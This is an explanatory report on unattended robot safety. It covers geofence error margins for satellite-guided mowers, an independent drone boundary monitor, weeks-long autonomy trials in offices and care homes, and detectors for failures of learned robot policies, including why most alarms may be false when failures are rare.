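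Dumberger and colleagues conclude that the robot will probably need differential GPS, which uses corrections from a reference station. The robot failed safely, stopping before it had gone anywhere. But on an embankment, a 30 m error in the opposite direction would have been dangerous, because a robot on the carriageway could have been located inside its permitted area. The filter did not protect against this, because it resets its inertial estimate only when it detects an error of more than 500 m. The team introduced that rule because the position estimate would otherwise start at zero coordinates, in the Atlantic, and take about half an hour to drift to Austria.

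The boundary can also be wrong. In the draft's list of corners, two points have the same longitude but map coordinates 10 km apart. This is presumably a misprint, because the fence worked properly when the position was correct. If the robot had used those coordinates, it would have enforced a boundary around the wrong piece of land.

### How large should the margin be?

How much error a geofence can tolerate depends on probability. In an illustrative case, a mower's position error perpendicular to the boundary is normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 m. The software raises an alarm when a reading places the mower more than 3 m outside the boundary.

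Suppose the mower is exactly at the boundary, where it is allowed to be. A false alarm needs an outward error of more than 3 m, or two standard deviations:

P(error > 3 m) = P(Z > 2) = 2.3%

Z is the error in standard deviations. With one reading per second, a mower working along the edge would produce about 82 false alarms an hour, which is too many for owners to tolerate.

Now suppose the mower is 6 m outside. The alarm fails only if the error brings the reading back by 3 m or more, so a single reading catches the mower with this probability:

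P(error > −3 m) = P(Z > −2) = 97.7%

Requiring three consecutive readings beyond the margin appears to prevent nearly all false alarms with little loss of detection. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm in any three readings is 0.023³, or about 0.0012%, which is roughly one false alarm for every 24 hours spent mowing along the edge. The chance of detecting the mower when it is 6 m outside falls to 0.977³, or 93.3%, but if the first three readings miss it, later ones probably won't.

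The errors in readings taken one second apart are not independent, because the satellites have barely moved, the atmosphere has hardly changed and the house wall is in the same place. If one reading is 3 m too far out, the next probably will be too. The table shows what happens if part of the error stays the same across all three readings. In the middle row, the constant part has a standard deviation of 1.2 m and the changing part 0.9 m, which combine to the same 1.5 m because 1.2² + 0.9² = 1.5².

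| Errors in three consecutive readings | False alarm at the boundary | Detection at 6 m outside |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0012% | 93.3% |
| Partly shared | 0.29% | 94.7% |
| Identical | 2.3% | 97.7% |

Partly shared errors make false alarms about 250 times as likely as the simple calculation suggests. If the errors are identical, the second and third readings add no information, and the owner gains nothing from the 2-second wait. Taking ten readings a second would shorten the wait, but the errors in readings so close together are even more alike. Waiting for the errors to change substantially could take minutes, and a mower moving at 0.5 m/s covers 60 m in two minutes.

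The normal distribution also greatly underestimates how often large errors occur. The mulching robot's 30 m error would be 20 standard deviations here, which a normal distribution would practically never produce, yet the team encountered it on their first attempt in the field. A margin based on the distribution protects against everyday scatter, but the mower needs a separate safeguard against occasional gross errors.

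The same arithmetic applies with a standard deviation of 2 cm. A margin of 4 cm gives false alarms in 2.3% of readings at the boundary and catches a mower 8 cm outside in 97.7% of single readings and 93.3% of triples. Widening the margin to 10 cm, or five standard deviations, reduces false alarms to about one in 3.5 million readings, or one every 40 days of continuous mowing along the edge at one reading per second. A mower 20 cm outside would still set off the alarm almost every time.

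Whether satellite positioning can replace the wire depends on this difference. Suppose a mower is 60 cm long and the designer wants it to go no more than one machine length past the boundary in 97.7% of cases. With an error of 1.5 m, it has to turn 2.4 m before the edge, even if it could stop instantly. On a square lawn of 10 m by 10 m, that leaves 5.2 m by 5.2 m to mow, about 27% of the grass. With an error of 2 cm, it can mow right up to the edge.

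The 2 cm accuracy holds only while the mower receives corrections and its software has the right number of wavelengths between each satellite and the receiver. A wrong number shifts a whole run of readings together, so checking three or even thirty in a row will not reveal the error.

### A boundary monitor with its own power switch

Better positioning doesn't help if the software that uses it has crashed. Stevens and Atkins (2016), in *Multi-Mode Guidance for an Independent Multicopter Geofencing System*, point out that drones commonly run the geofence on the same hardware and software as the autopilot, so a single fault can disable both. Dill and colleagues describe a 2010 test in which a navy drone helicopter, an MQ-8 Fire Scout, stopped responding to commands and entered the protected airspace around Washington.

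NASA's Langley Research Center developed Safeguard, a separate box that can go on almost any small or midsize drone. It has its own satellite receiver, inertial sensor and altimeter. It also has two output lines: a warning line to the autopilot, and a terminate line that bypasses the autopilot and can cut power to the motors or release a parachute.

Safeguard uses three boundaries. Before the flight, the operator loads the hard boundary, which the drone must never cross. Safeguard continuously calculates ε, the greatest distance the drone could still travel after losing power, and sets the terminate boundary that far inside the hard one. The warning boundary is further inside, at a distance that depends on ε multiplied by a factor above 1 chosen by the operator.

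The boundaries have to move because a drone that loses power travels farther sideways as it falls if it was flying faster. Ignoring air resistance and wind, a drone falling from 30 m takes roughly 2.5 seconds to reach the ground. In that time it would travel about 5 m sideways at 2 m/s and about 20 m at 8 m/s. A fixed buffer would either waste space at low speed or be too small to be safe at high speed.

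In *SAFEGUARD*, Young, Dill and colleagues tested Safeguard on an eight-rotor drone over the Langley campus. They first flew the drone repeatedly across the edge of a rectangle, with Safeguard's outputs disconnected so that it couldn't interfere, and found no false alarms or missed detections. Next they sent the drone along a road at 8 m/s towards a forbidden junction. The warning made it back away. It approached twice more, getting closer each time because it was flying more slowly. Finally, they set the autopilot to ignore every command, including the warning. The drone flew on to the terminate boundary, where Safeguard triggered a landing before the drone could enter the forbidden zone.

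The results come from the system's own developers, and the paper doesn't give how many crossings the record of no failures is based on. In many flights, crossing the terminate line triggered a landing instead of cutting the power, to avoid damaging the aircraft. The team was still working on how wind affects ε.

Safeguard uses two methods to decide whether the drone is inside the boundary, the ray test and the winding number, which counts how many times the boundary goes round the drone's position. Dill and colleagues used a theorem prover to check many of the core functions, then compared the code with its mathematical specification on 500 polygons with 200 test points each. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, which no computer has, so when the code and specification disagreed about a point, the team checked that the point lay very close to an edge. Young and colleagues report that the formal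 work exposed awkward geometries.

A building can block or reflect satellite signals to both Safeguard's receiver and the drone's own. For places where this is likely, the team added Locata, a positioning system that uses transmitters on the ground. It needs equipment around the site, which would be a considerable burden for someone mowing a lawn.

A mower is much easier to stop than a drone. On level ground, cutting the power to its wheels and blades leaves it standing on the lawn, so the terminate boundary can be close to the hard one. A second position source can be simple. The owner of a satellite-guided mower could lay a wire only along the side that faces the road and fit the mower with a separate coil and relay that cut the power when it crosses the wire. This would work even if the satellite position were off by 30 m or the navigation software had frozen, but it would not stop a mower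 that left by another side.

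## Research robots left to run for days or weeks

University experiments give a better idea of how often robots fail in weeks of ordinary use than stories about escaped vacuums do, because researchers kept robots running in working buildings and counted what went wrong. The STRANDS project did this in two settings: the offices of the security company G4S in Tewkesbury, England, and the Haus der Barmherzigkeit, a large care home for elderly people in Vienna. The office robot checked fire doors and looked for people or objects that departed from the usual pattern. The care home robot guided visitors, showed the day's menu and helped with walking therapy. Both were SCITOS A5s, a wheeled model that runs for 12 hours on one charge and can dock with its charger by itself.

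Hawes and colleagues report four deployments, which together covered 116 km and 8,444 tasks.

| Deployment | Runs | Longest run | Total running time | Autonomy percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care 2014 | 18 | 7 days 3 h | 20 days 19 h | 38.8% |
| Security 2014 | 18 | 6 days 19 h | 21 days 0 h | 18.3% |
| Care 2015 | 5 | 15 days 6 h | 27 days 8 h | 53.5% |
| Security 2015 | 2 | 28 days 0 h | 35 days 3 h | 51.1% |

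The length of a run is its total system lifetime. The clock goes back to zero when the robot has a failure it cannot recover from, or when an expert has to step in without the robot having asked. A robot that sat on its charger for a month would score very well, so the team added a second measure:

autonomy percentage = time spent on tasks / time the robot was allowed to operate

The allowed time was typically office hours, so the robot worked much less than the 28-day length of the run suggests. If office hours means eight hours on 20 working days, the robot was allowed to work for 160 hours. At 51.1%, it would have spent about 82 of the 672 hours in those 28 days on tasks.

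The choice of measure also affects which designs look better. Hawes and colleagues compare their STRANDS robots with the CoBots, four office robots that covered 1,006 km in three years. The CoBots could not charge themselves, so that distance was spread over 3,199 runs averaging 23 minutes. The STRANDS robots averaged 58 hours per run but covered about a ninth of the distance.

### Why the runs ended

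In 2014, most failures came from the project's own software, which crashed or locked up. The team then rewrote much of its error handling, and the 2015 deployments had only seven runs in total. Two ended because of bugs in the project's software, four because of other software or hardware, such as USB drivers and power cables, and one because a decorator switched the robot off. The 28-day run stopped when the motors no longer responded to commands, a fault that a firmware update later fixed. The other run in that deployment lasted about a week, so the 28-day record was not typical.

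People helped the robots far more than seven times. The robots depended on help from ordinary staff, which doesn't reset the clock. When something pressed the bumper, a hardware cut-off stopped the robot from driving, and it had to ask someone nearby to push it clear. In 2015 the robots made 325 such requests, and 177 of them solved the problem, or nearly three a day, in buildings where someone usually walked past. In an empty house, the same robot would have stayed against the first obstacle that pressed its bumper.

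### How such a robot monitors itself

A STRANDS robot runs many separate programs that exchange messages. The system relaunches any program that crashes. It also restarts a program that sends messages less often than it should, much as an outside monitor would after a missing heartbeat. This check measures only the rate of the messages, so a localisation program that sends wrong positions at the right rate passes.

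When a task fails or exceeds its maximum duration, the software stops or restarts the behaviour so that it doesn't block the day's remaining tasks. Charging is also a task, so the scheduler can reserve time for it.

Navigation needs the most attention, because a robot that gets stuck can't return to its charger. The STRANDS robots travel between approved points on the map, and their software monitors each leg. If a robot can't find a path, it waits and retries. If that doesn't work, it reverses along its route, using a camera to see behind it, and then asks for help on its screen and aloud. The team counted a recovery as successful if no other failure followed within one minute or one metre. By that standard, 900 of the 2,288 attempts in 2015 (39%) succeeded. Driving harder to get off a carpet worked in only 16 of 263 attempts.

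The robots also recorded how long each leg of a journey took and whether it succeeded. The software used these records to identify which routes tended to cause trouble at which times, and chose others. Every time a robot docked, the software reset its estimated position to the known position of the dock, so localisation errors could build up only between charges.

A later inspection system, described in *AutoInspect* (Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues, including Hawes, 2024), has a stricter battery rule. When the battery runs low, a monitor blocks every mission, including one that a person has just ordered, and sends the robot to the nearest charging station. The paper reports two long deployments of a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot in Oxfordshire, one for 49 days at a robot test site and one for 35 days in the hall of the JET fusion reactor. The software runs entirely on the robot and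 needs a network only to receive orders. The robot can therefore keep working when the connection drops, but nobody elsewhere can see what it is doing until the connection returns.

### Following one fault through Sobi

In *Sobi*, Stuede, Westermann and colleagues (2021) point out that earlier papers call monitoring important without presenting the methods, and they describe their own in detail. Sobi is a 150 kg information robot at Leibniz University Hannover. Its 16-day trial included 12 working days on which it patrolled one floor from 9 to 5, covering 66.6 km in total.

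Suppose that several office doors were shut when the team mapped the corridor and now stand open. The view no longer resembles the map, and Sobi loses its position. The monitoring system then works through these steps:

1. Detect the fault. The localisation software keeps looking for a match between what the sensors register and a place on the stored map. A monitor reports an error when there is no valid match.

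2. Choose a reaction. Another program collects the errors from all the monitors and runs through a behaviour tree, a branching structure of conditions and actions whose order determines which error comes first.

3. Turn slowly on the spot, so that the sensors take in more of the surroundings. Sobi did this 76 times in the trial, and it was enough in 84.2% of cases.

4. Restart the localisation software and turn again. This happened 12 times and worked in two-thirds of them.

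5. Call a person. Sobi sends an instant message with a link to a list of supervisors. One of them opens the page and marks the robot's position on the map, and the others receive an all-clear. Sobi made four such calls, and all of them solved the problem.

Sobi follows a similar sequence when its path is blocked. It waited and retried 194 times, reversed 41 times and asked a supervisor to drive it five times, for example when a fire door was closed. Across both kinds of fault, it made 270 first attempts at recovery and called a person nine times, or about once for every 30 first attempts. A call usually took less than a minute of the supervisor's time, not counting the time the robot waited for someone to read the message.

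The localisation monitor reacts only when the software finds no match, so if the software picks the wrong one of two similar stretches of corridor, the monitor does not detect the failure.

Staff also had to step in four times when Sobi had not requested help. Twice, a software error prevented the signal to go and charge from being sent. Once, the robot shut down after a failed docking attempt, and someone had to switch it back on by hand. In the remaining case, the monitoring system itself got stuck in a loop, restarting programs ten times in under three minutes, and Sobi could not continue.

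No call went out during that loop because the only listed reaction to a crashed program is to restart it, whereas navigation and localisation errors end with a request to a supervisor. Limiting the number of restarts and then calling a supervisor would have fixed this. The network monitor has a related weakness. It reacts to a fault by sending a message, which may not get through if the network itself has failed.

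Sobi's mean total system lifetime was 56.7 hours, but that includes nights on the charger. It moved for only 65.4 hours in total, so staff intervened without being asked once per 16 hours of driving. Including Sobi's nine calls for help, someone had to help once every 5 hours of driving, or every 5 km. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) similarly uses the mean time and mean distance between interventions, measures taken from research on automated driving. These are more informative than total system lifetime for an owner who wants to leave a robot alone all day.

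### A stop that doesn't rely on the map

Sobi's recoveries all run in software, but a robot at Queensland University of Technology also had a safety layer that didn't rely on software. In their risk assessment, its team judged the worst outcome to be the 75 kg robot falling down the stairs and injuring someone. Dayoub, Morris and Corke (2015), in *Rubbing Shoulders With Mobile Service Robots*, describe how they laid magnetic strips, sold for household vacuums, under the carpet and stuck reflective tape to the ceiling near stairs, lifts and emergency exits. Two sets of sensors on the robot, one for each marking, connected directly to its emergency stop. A broken wire or a sensor without power also stopped the robot, and a person then had to find the cause and turn a key before it could move again.

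A separate microcontroller capped the speed at 0.4 m/s and checked that the main software was still sending regular motor commands. These precautions were justified, because when people crowded around the lifts, the robot sometimes lost its exact position and tried to dock with the corner of a vending machine, whose outline resembled the charger's. If no current flowed through the charging contacts after a minute of trying, the robot went back to its starting point and approached again.

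Before the university allowed unattended operation, the team employed a student to follow the robot and record events in a logbook. After that period passed without a major incident, a researcher checked on the robot occasionally during the day. The robot eventually covered 150 km in six months, but that total includes a public exhibition under constant supervision and a partly supervised stint in a bookshop.

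### Kuri, a robot without a map

Nanavati, Takayama and colleagues, in *Not All Who Wander Are Lost*, gave up localisation. Kuri is a small home robot whose laser scanner can detect walls only up to 2.3 m away. In the wide corridors of a University of Washington building, its position estimate became inaccurate within about 9 m, and it drove up to walls and sometimes hit them while trying to go around. The team therefore wrote software that lets it wander without estimating its position.

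Kuri keeps a small map of nearby obstacles and compares 24 directions. It picks the direction with the fewest obstacles. If several tie, it picks the one closest to its previous heading. This second rule matters because an earlier version, which chose a direction at random every 3 m, mostly went back and forth over the same few metres. If Kuri hasn't moved a metre in 30 seconds, it tries turning, reversing and wriggling left and right.

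In the summer of 2021, the robot Kuri wandered for 32 hours over four days, taking photographs for people who were working from home. It covered all the corridors on the floor, roughly 370 m. A researcher spent about half an hour helping it, or 1.6% of the running time. Twelve of the 16 interventions were putting Kuri on its charger, because it couldn't determine its location and so couldn't drive back by itself. Kuri sent a message each time its battery ran low, and the battery never ran out.

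The other four interventions were rescues from a ledge beside some banisters, and Kuri didn't ask for any of them. The helper noticed by checking its camera feed every few hours and seeing that the picture wasn't changing. With a check every three hours, a robot that gets stuck at a random moment waits an hour and a half on average before anyone checks. Kuri's software already measured whether it was making progress, so it could have sent a message as soon as its recovery moves failed. Nanavati and colleagues suggest a future extension in which the robot asks for help when it is stuck.

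Taking pictures in corridors needs very little localisation because it doesn't matter which corridor the robot is in. Kuri was also slow, moving at no more than 0.15 m/s, and doors kept it out of the stairwells. If someone had propped one open, Kuri could not have checked its position against a stored boundary, because it had neither. Its task was harmless on that floor, but running the same software near an open street door would not be.

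### People nearby and failures that nobody recorded

Research staff or other helpers were close by in all these trials, as is common in the field. *Designing for Robot Wranglers* (Porfirio, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 research papers that mention robot wranglers, the people who keep robots charged, working and out of trouble. In most of the papers that describe physical wrangling, the wrangler is in the same place as the robot. The success rates therefore reflect the work of both the robots and the people around them, and would probably be lower for the robots alone.

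The failure counts include only failures that a monitor detected or a person noticed. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) gives misrecognised objects and speech as examples of errors that robots can't detect. Such errors were possible in Sobi's trial, which took place during the pandemic. The robot asked people to put on a mask if its camera software found their faces uncovered, and it counted 101 such faces. Some of those people may well have been wearing masks, since the software made errors in testing, but a mistaken request would not have affected any of the reliability figures.

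Neither Hawes and colleagues nor Stuede and colleagues report how long a failure lasted before a person noticed it, which is what an absent owner would most want to know. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends that long trials log missed dockings, network drops, clock drift and recovery time. Recovery time is useful only if it is measured from the start of the fault. Otherwise, a robot could be stuck on a ledge for three hours before anyone noticed, and its recovery time would be recorded as only the two minutes it took to rescue it.

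### More recent trials

It is hard to find a run from 2025 or 2026 to compare with the 28 days in Tewkesbury, partly because newer work measures other things. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Schulze and colleagues, whose wheeled robot carried items and messages through an elderly-care facility and a university office building. The robot could open doors with its arm and ride the lifts, and the STRANDS robots did neither. It completed 88.6% of 79 runs at one site and 80.0% of 40 at the other. These are success rates per mission, so they don't show how long the robot could go without help.

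The android in *Cybernetic Android Avatar "Yui"* (2026) ran longer, for a total of about 1,131 hours across two units during the 2025 Expo in Osaka. But people controlled it remotely for some of that time, and the research team decided each day whether it was fit to operate.

Robots that run on a learned policy, a neural network that turns sensor readings into actions, have had much shorter trials. *Habilis-β* (2026) tests its robot in continuous runs, typically of one hour, compared with 672 hours in Tewkesbury. It counts an intervention whenever the robot exceeds the time limit for a task or an operator stops it. Continuous runs are a stricter test than isolated attempts, because small errors can accumulate from one cycle to the next. But even an hour with no interventions would be statistically compatible with an underlying rate of up to three an hour.

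## Failure detectors for robots with learned behaviour

The STRANDS robots and Sobi ran software whose steps could fail in ways that another program could detect and respond to. A learned policy has no such steps and outputs the next few movements whatever its cameras show. If the gripper closes on air instead of a cup, the network may still output the movements that usually follow a grasp, so the arm moves smoothly to the shelf with an empty gripper. The software hasn't crashed, so restarting it wouldn't help.

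Small changes in lighting, object shape or the wording of an instruction can cause such failures, as Agia points out in the Stanford doctoral thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026). Sometimes the arm jitters between two plans. Other times the robot moves steadily but stalls, drifts away from the object or puts it in the wrong place. In these steady failures, the policy's output gives no sign that anything is wrong, so something outside the policy has to check the result.

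### Rules written in advance

A designer can use temporal logic to state exactly what the robot must never do and what it must always finish. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains the standard version, which adds "next", "eventually", "always" and "until" to ordinary logical words such as "and" and "not". Signal temporal logic extends this to measurements, so the designer can set a threshold for a sensor reading and a time limit on "always", "eventually" and "until".

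Suppose a household robot fills a glass at the kitchen tap, and the pipe has a flow meter. An illustrative rule for this robot is:

□(F ⇒ ◇[0, 120 s] ¬F)

F means that water is flowing at 0.5 litres a minute or more, □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually" and ¬ means "not". In words, whenever water is running, it must stop within 120 seconds. The monitor starts a timer when F becomes true, clears it when F becomes false and raises an alarm if the timer reaches 120 seconds. Without the time limit, the monitor could never raise an alarm, because the robot might still turn the tap off later.

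Signal temporal logic also gives a score, called robustness, that measures how far the robot is from breaking the rule or how badly it has broken it. If the tap runs at 6 litres a minute for the whole 120 seconds, the score is 0.5 − 6 = −5.5. If the robot nearly closes the tap, leaving a flow of 0.8 litres a minute, the score is −0.3. The monitor could send a routine message for the trickle and an urgent one for the open tap.

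The rule needs no training data and works from the first day. The flow meter is independent of the robot's cameras, so the check still works when the policy mistakes a running tap for a closed one. But someone has to think of the rule beforehand and find a sensor for it, and no meter measures whether a shirt is properly folded. A program could judge the shirt from camera images, but then the rule is only as reliable as that program.

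### A statistical model of normal behaviour

Other detectors learn from recordings of the robot working properly and raise an alarm when its behaviour differs too much. Azzalini, Castellini and colleagues (2020), in *HMMs for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Robots*, from the University of Verona and two universities in Milan, use a hidden Markov model. It describes a routine as a few states, each with its typical readings and with probabilities of changing to the other states. Their detector works as follows:

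1. Fit the model to a recording of normal operation. The inputs are simple: heading, speed, acceleration and position, once a second.

2. During operation, take the latest readings in a sliding window. The team used 50 readings, so the window covers 50 seconds.

3. Work out which state the robot was probably in for most of the window.

4. Compare the readings from that state with the model's typical readings for it, using the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

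5. Raise a warning if the distance exceeds a threshold.

For a single reading with the same spread s in both distributions and averages m₁ and m₂, the squared distance that the detector uses is:

H² = 1 − exp(−(m₁ − m₂)² / (8s²))

If a robot normally drives at 0.4 m/s with a spread of 0.05 m/s, an average of 0.5 m/s over the window gives a score of 0.39, and 0.7 m/s gives 0.99. A fixed scale makes the threshold easier to choose. Azzalini and colleagues suggest setting it to suit the application, lower where the robot could hurt someone and higher where it is expensive for a person to check each alarm.

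Researchers tested the sliding window on a small boat that measured water quality on Lake Garda. They trained the model on the first day's run and tested it on the eleventh day's, when the boat went off course and changed speed. The Hellinger score separated normal from abnormal readings 6% better than the usual likelihood score, on a measure that covers all possible thresholds. Because the measure isn't tied to one threshold, the result doesn't give a detection rate or warning time that an owner could expect.

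The team also studied a home robot. Giraff-X, an assistant for elderly people living alone, drives from room to room until it finds the person, delivers a message and returns to its charger. In nine days in a test house, it made 149 runs, and an expert labelled four of them anomalous. Because the expert labelled whole runs, the team didn't use the sliding window. Instead, they fitted a new model to each finished run and compared it with the model of a normal run to the same room. The models of all four anomalous runs differed clearly from the normal ones, while those of the other runs differed little. One normal run per room was enough for training.

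However, an anomalous run is not necessarily a failed one. In two of the four runs, the robot found the person somewhere unexpected and correctly changed its route to reach them. In another, it drove faster than usual. In the fourth, it got stuck beside some furniture. Of the four alarms, only the last would have given an owner a clear reason to go home. A stuck robot may never finish its run, so a check on finished runs also needs a time limit.

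### Comparing a policy's successive plans

Speed and heading reveal little about whether an arm is closing a box correctly, so Agia's detector, Sentinel, uses the policy's own plans and a separate check on progress. Many learned policies plan a sequence of movements, carry out the first part and then plan again. If a policy plans 16 movements and carries out 8, the last 8 of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one. These should largely agree when the policy is working well.

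Comparing one old plan with one new plan isn't enough, because a policy can have several good options. It may pass an obstacle on the left in one sample and on the right in the next, just by chance. Sentinel therefore samples a whole batch of plans each time and measures the statistical distance between the two batches over the shared moments. It adds up these distances during the task:

total = D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + …

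Adding them up also catches a robot that jitters slightly all the time without ever making one large jump. Agia set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the totals from successful trial runs, using 50 runs for each simulated task and 10 for a real one. Neither the policy nor the detector needs examples of failure for training.

If future successful runs resemble the trial runs, this method limits how often they cause false alarms. With only ten trial runs, the limit is loose, because even if the threshold is set at the highest of the ten totals, the next successful run has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding it.

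The progress check uses a vision-language model, a general AI model that accepts images and text. The model receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and classifies the task as going well or failing. In a simulated box-closing task, GPT-4o correctly classified 91% of successful runs when given the video, but classified all of them as failures when given only the latest image. It took 14 seconds on average to answer, which Agia considers acceptable because a stalled robot is less urgent than an erratic one.

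The two checks complement each other. On the box-closing task, where most failures were erratic, the consistency check detected 99% of failures, with false alarms on 6% of successful runs. On tasks where the policy usually failed steadily, the consistency check detected only 44% of failures. Adding the progress check raised this to 93%, but also caused false alarms on a further 7% of successful runs.

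In a real-world test, a mobile robot pushed a chair under a table. Sentinel detected all ten failed runs and gave a false alarm on one of ten successful runs. The alarms came 9.6 seconds into the run on average. Agia measures detection times from the start of a run, so they don't show how long the robot had already been failing. Agia also acknowledges that other types of failure may exist, that detection isn't guaranteed and that Sentinel detects failures as they happen rather than predicting them.

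### Monitoring with cameras alone

Sentinel's consistency check needs access to the policy, whereas *RoboMonitor*, from Siemens, uses only the instruction and recent camera images. It can therefore monitor a robot whose policy another company keeps secret. It outputs the current phase of the task, such as picking or placing, and the probabilities that the task has failed or is complete.

The team first trained its image-processing network on 25 hours of recordings from 12 tasks and two types of robot, without labelling any failures. The network learned to predict future image features from the robot's state and commands, and to infer the commands from changes in the images. The team then trained the monitor on 52 or 100 recordings from four tasks, in which people had marked the phases, failures and completions.

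With 52 labelled recordings, the monitor identified the phase correctly 93.1% of the time but had more difficulty with failures. Its average precision for failures, a score from 0 to 100% that is higher when real failures are ranked above normal moments, was 45.9%, compared with 59.4% for a rival model with the same training. With 100 labelled recordings, it rose to 72.0%, ahead of the rival. The monitor therefore learned a lot from unlabelled recordings about what a task normally looks like, but it still needed labelled recordings to recognise failures.

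In the 40 real packing trials, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and 13 of the 15 recoveries worked. The robot completed 35 trials, and the other five match the three missed failures and two failed recoveries. In 40 simulated tool-sorting trials, the monitor detected 11 of 12 failures, again without a false recovery. It analysed each set of images in about 0.2 seconds. *RoboMonitor* doesn't explain how the team set the alarm threshold or how long after a failure the alarms came, so another team would have trouble reproducing the balance between misses and false alarms.

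Like the nuclear inspection robot's safety program, the monitor shares its sensors with the system it checks. If the gripper hides a dropped cup from every camera, the monitor and the system may both treat the cup as still in the gripper.

### Predicting what an action will do

A monitor that examines only the present may raise the alarm too late, for example after a cup has fallen. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also predicts what the policy's next movements will do. One network, the detector, turns the current camera images into a compact description and gives it a risk score. A second, the predictor, uses this description and the planned movements to estimate what the description will be after the movements finish, usually ten control steps later. The monitor scores the predicted description in the same way and raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold.

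Training uses successful and failed runs, but people only have to mark which is which. Every frame of a successful run gets a target risk of 0. In a failed run of T frames, numbered from 0, frame t gets:

target risk = t / (T − 1)

For a failed run, the detector's target rises steadily from 0 to 1. This is a rough guess, because a robot may work perfectly for most of a run and then drop something, but it saves people from marking when each failure began. When the target was instead 1 for every frame of a failed run, the detector raised alarms much later.

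The team set the thresholds using separate successful runs. The thresholds vary during the task because some risk is normal when a gripper touches an object. The setting α determines roughly what share of successful runs each network may flag. With two networks, the combined share could be up to twice α.

In simulation at α = 15%, ReAP had similar detection rates for two published policies, OpenVLA and π₀, but very different false alarm rates, so a buyer would need to know both rates. For OpenVLA, it detected 62 of 75 failures (83%) and gave false alarms on 21 of 75 successful runs (28%). For π₀, it detected 51 of 60 failures (85%) and gave false alarms on 3 of 90 successful runs (3%).

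On failed OpenVLA runs, alarms came before the failure by an average of 8% of the run's length, or about 43 of 535 frames. For π₀, the average lead was 4.5%. These figures are approximate because an AI model estimated when each failure began. For OpenVLA, the predictor forecasts only one step ahead, so its forecasts can't directly account for a 43-frame lead. Some of the early alarms may have been coincidental, since more than a quarter of successful runs also set off alarms.

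The team tested the monitor on a real two-armed robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes, with 40 runs of each task. They report a balanced accuracy of 71% for cloth, 90% for plates and 80% for cubes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without a false alarm, so random alarms would score 50%. The monitor recorded its alarms without stopping the robot, so these tests don't show whether an alarm would have prevented damage.

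### When most alarms are false

A detection rate and a false alarm rate don't tell the recipient how likely an alarm is to be real. That also depends on how often the robot fails. If f is the share of tasks that fail, d the share of failures that the monitor detects and a the share of successful tasks that cause a false alarm, then:

share of alarms that are real = d × f / (d × f + a × (1 − f))

The table applies this to an illustrative monitor with d = 95% and a = 5%.

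| Tasks that fail | Real alarms per 1,000 tasks | False alarms per 1,000 tasks | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 20% | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |

As a robot improves, each alarm becomes less likely to indicate a real failure, even though the monitor is as good as before. The usual way of setting thresholds makes this hard to avoid. Agia, Liu and colleagues, and *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), which monitors signals inside the policy's network, all base the threshold on the share of successful runs that would cause an alarm. This keeps the number of false alarms roughly constant while the number of real alarms falls.

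Test sets understate the share of alarms that would be false in normal use, because they contain so many failures. In ReAP's results for π₀, 40% of the runs were failures, and 51 of the 54 alarms (94%) were real. If the policy failed in only 1% of tasks and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 20% of alarms would be real. For OpenVLA, the share of real alarms would fall from 75% to 3%.

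If 1% of tasks fail, an owner at work would receive about five false alarms for every real one. The owner would soon be tempted to ignore them all, since 99% of tasks succeed anyway, but ignoring them would make the monitor useless.

A paid supervisor can cope with the same alarms more easily. Suppose one person supervises 50 robots that each do 40 tasks a day. At a 1% failure rate, the supervisor would receive about 19 real alarms and 99 false ones. Checking them all at a minute each would take about two hours, and the supervisor would still have to take every alarm seriously, even after dozens of false ones.

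For 83% of alarms to be real at a 1% failure rate, the monitor would have to cut false alarms from 5% of successful tasks to 0.2%. Demonstrating a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 successful tasks without one false alarm. *RoboMonitor* reports 80 trials in total, including those with failures.

Requiring two monitors to agree before raising an alarm reduces false alarms, but usually by less than it would if their errors were independent, which they rarely are. Two monitors with the illustrative rates and independent errors would jointly detect 90% of failures, and 78% of their alarms would be real at a 1% failure rate. On the 75 successful OpenVLA runs, ReAP's predictor gave 13 false alarms and its detector gave 14. Both flagged the same run 6 times, compared with about 2.4 expected if their errors were independent. Requiring agreement also reduced the number of failures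 detected from 62 to 41.

A more practical policy is to let the robot respond first, as Sobi did, and call a person only if its recovery fails. In RoboMonitor's 40 packing trials, this policy would have produced two calls, one for each failed recovery, but none for the three missed failures. With this policy, a false alarm usually wastes a few seconds.

Retries can themselves cause failures. *CheckVLA* (2026) describes a monitor that also corrects the robot's plan during long tasks. The paper attributes 5.0% of 140 remaining failures to unnecessary interventions in runs that were going well, and 7.1% to corrections that set the task back or triggered repeatedly.

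### From a short task to a day at home

Most of these tests use short tasks with a clear beginning and end, such as closing a box. A robot alone at home might do 40 tasks in a day. If it failed at 1% of them and its detector raised false alarms on 5% of the successful ones, there would be about two false alarms a day and a real one every two or three days. Only about one day in eight would pass without a false alarm.

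Sentinel and ReAP both need a record of when each task starts. Sentinel's total can only grow, so it has to return to zero at the start of each task, or a long enough day would always trigger the alarm. ReAP's thresholds vary with how far the robot should have got in the task. These detectors don't cover a robot that wanders off between tasks, so a position check is still necessary.

New surroundings and new tasks are a bigger problem. Agia's team compared Sentinel with three detectors that react to unfamiliar camera images. When they changed the size and shape of the box, all three raised false alarms on every run in which the policy coped with the change. Sentinel's consistency check raised them on only 7% of those runs. In a home, where somebody moves a chair or buys a different brand of milk every week, a detector that treats anything unfamiliar as a failure would raise alarms almost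 constantly.

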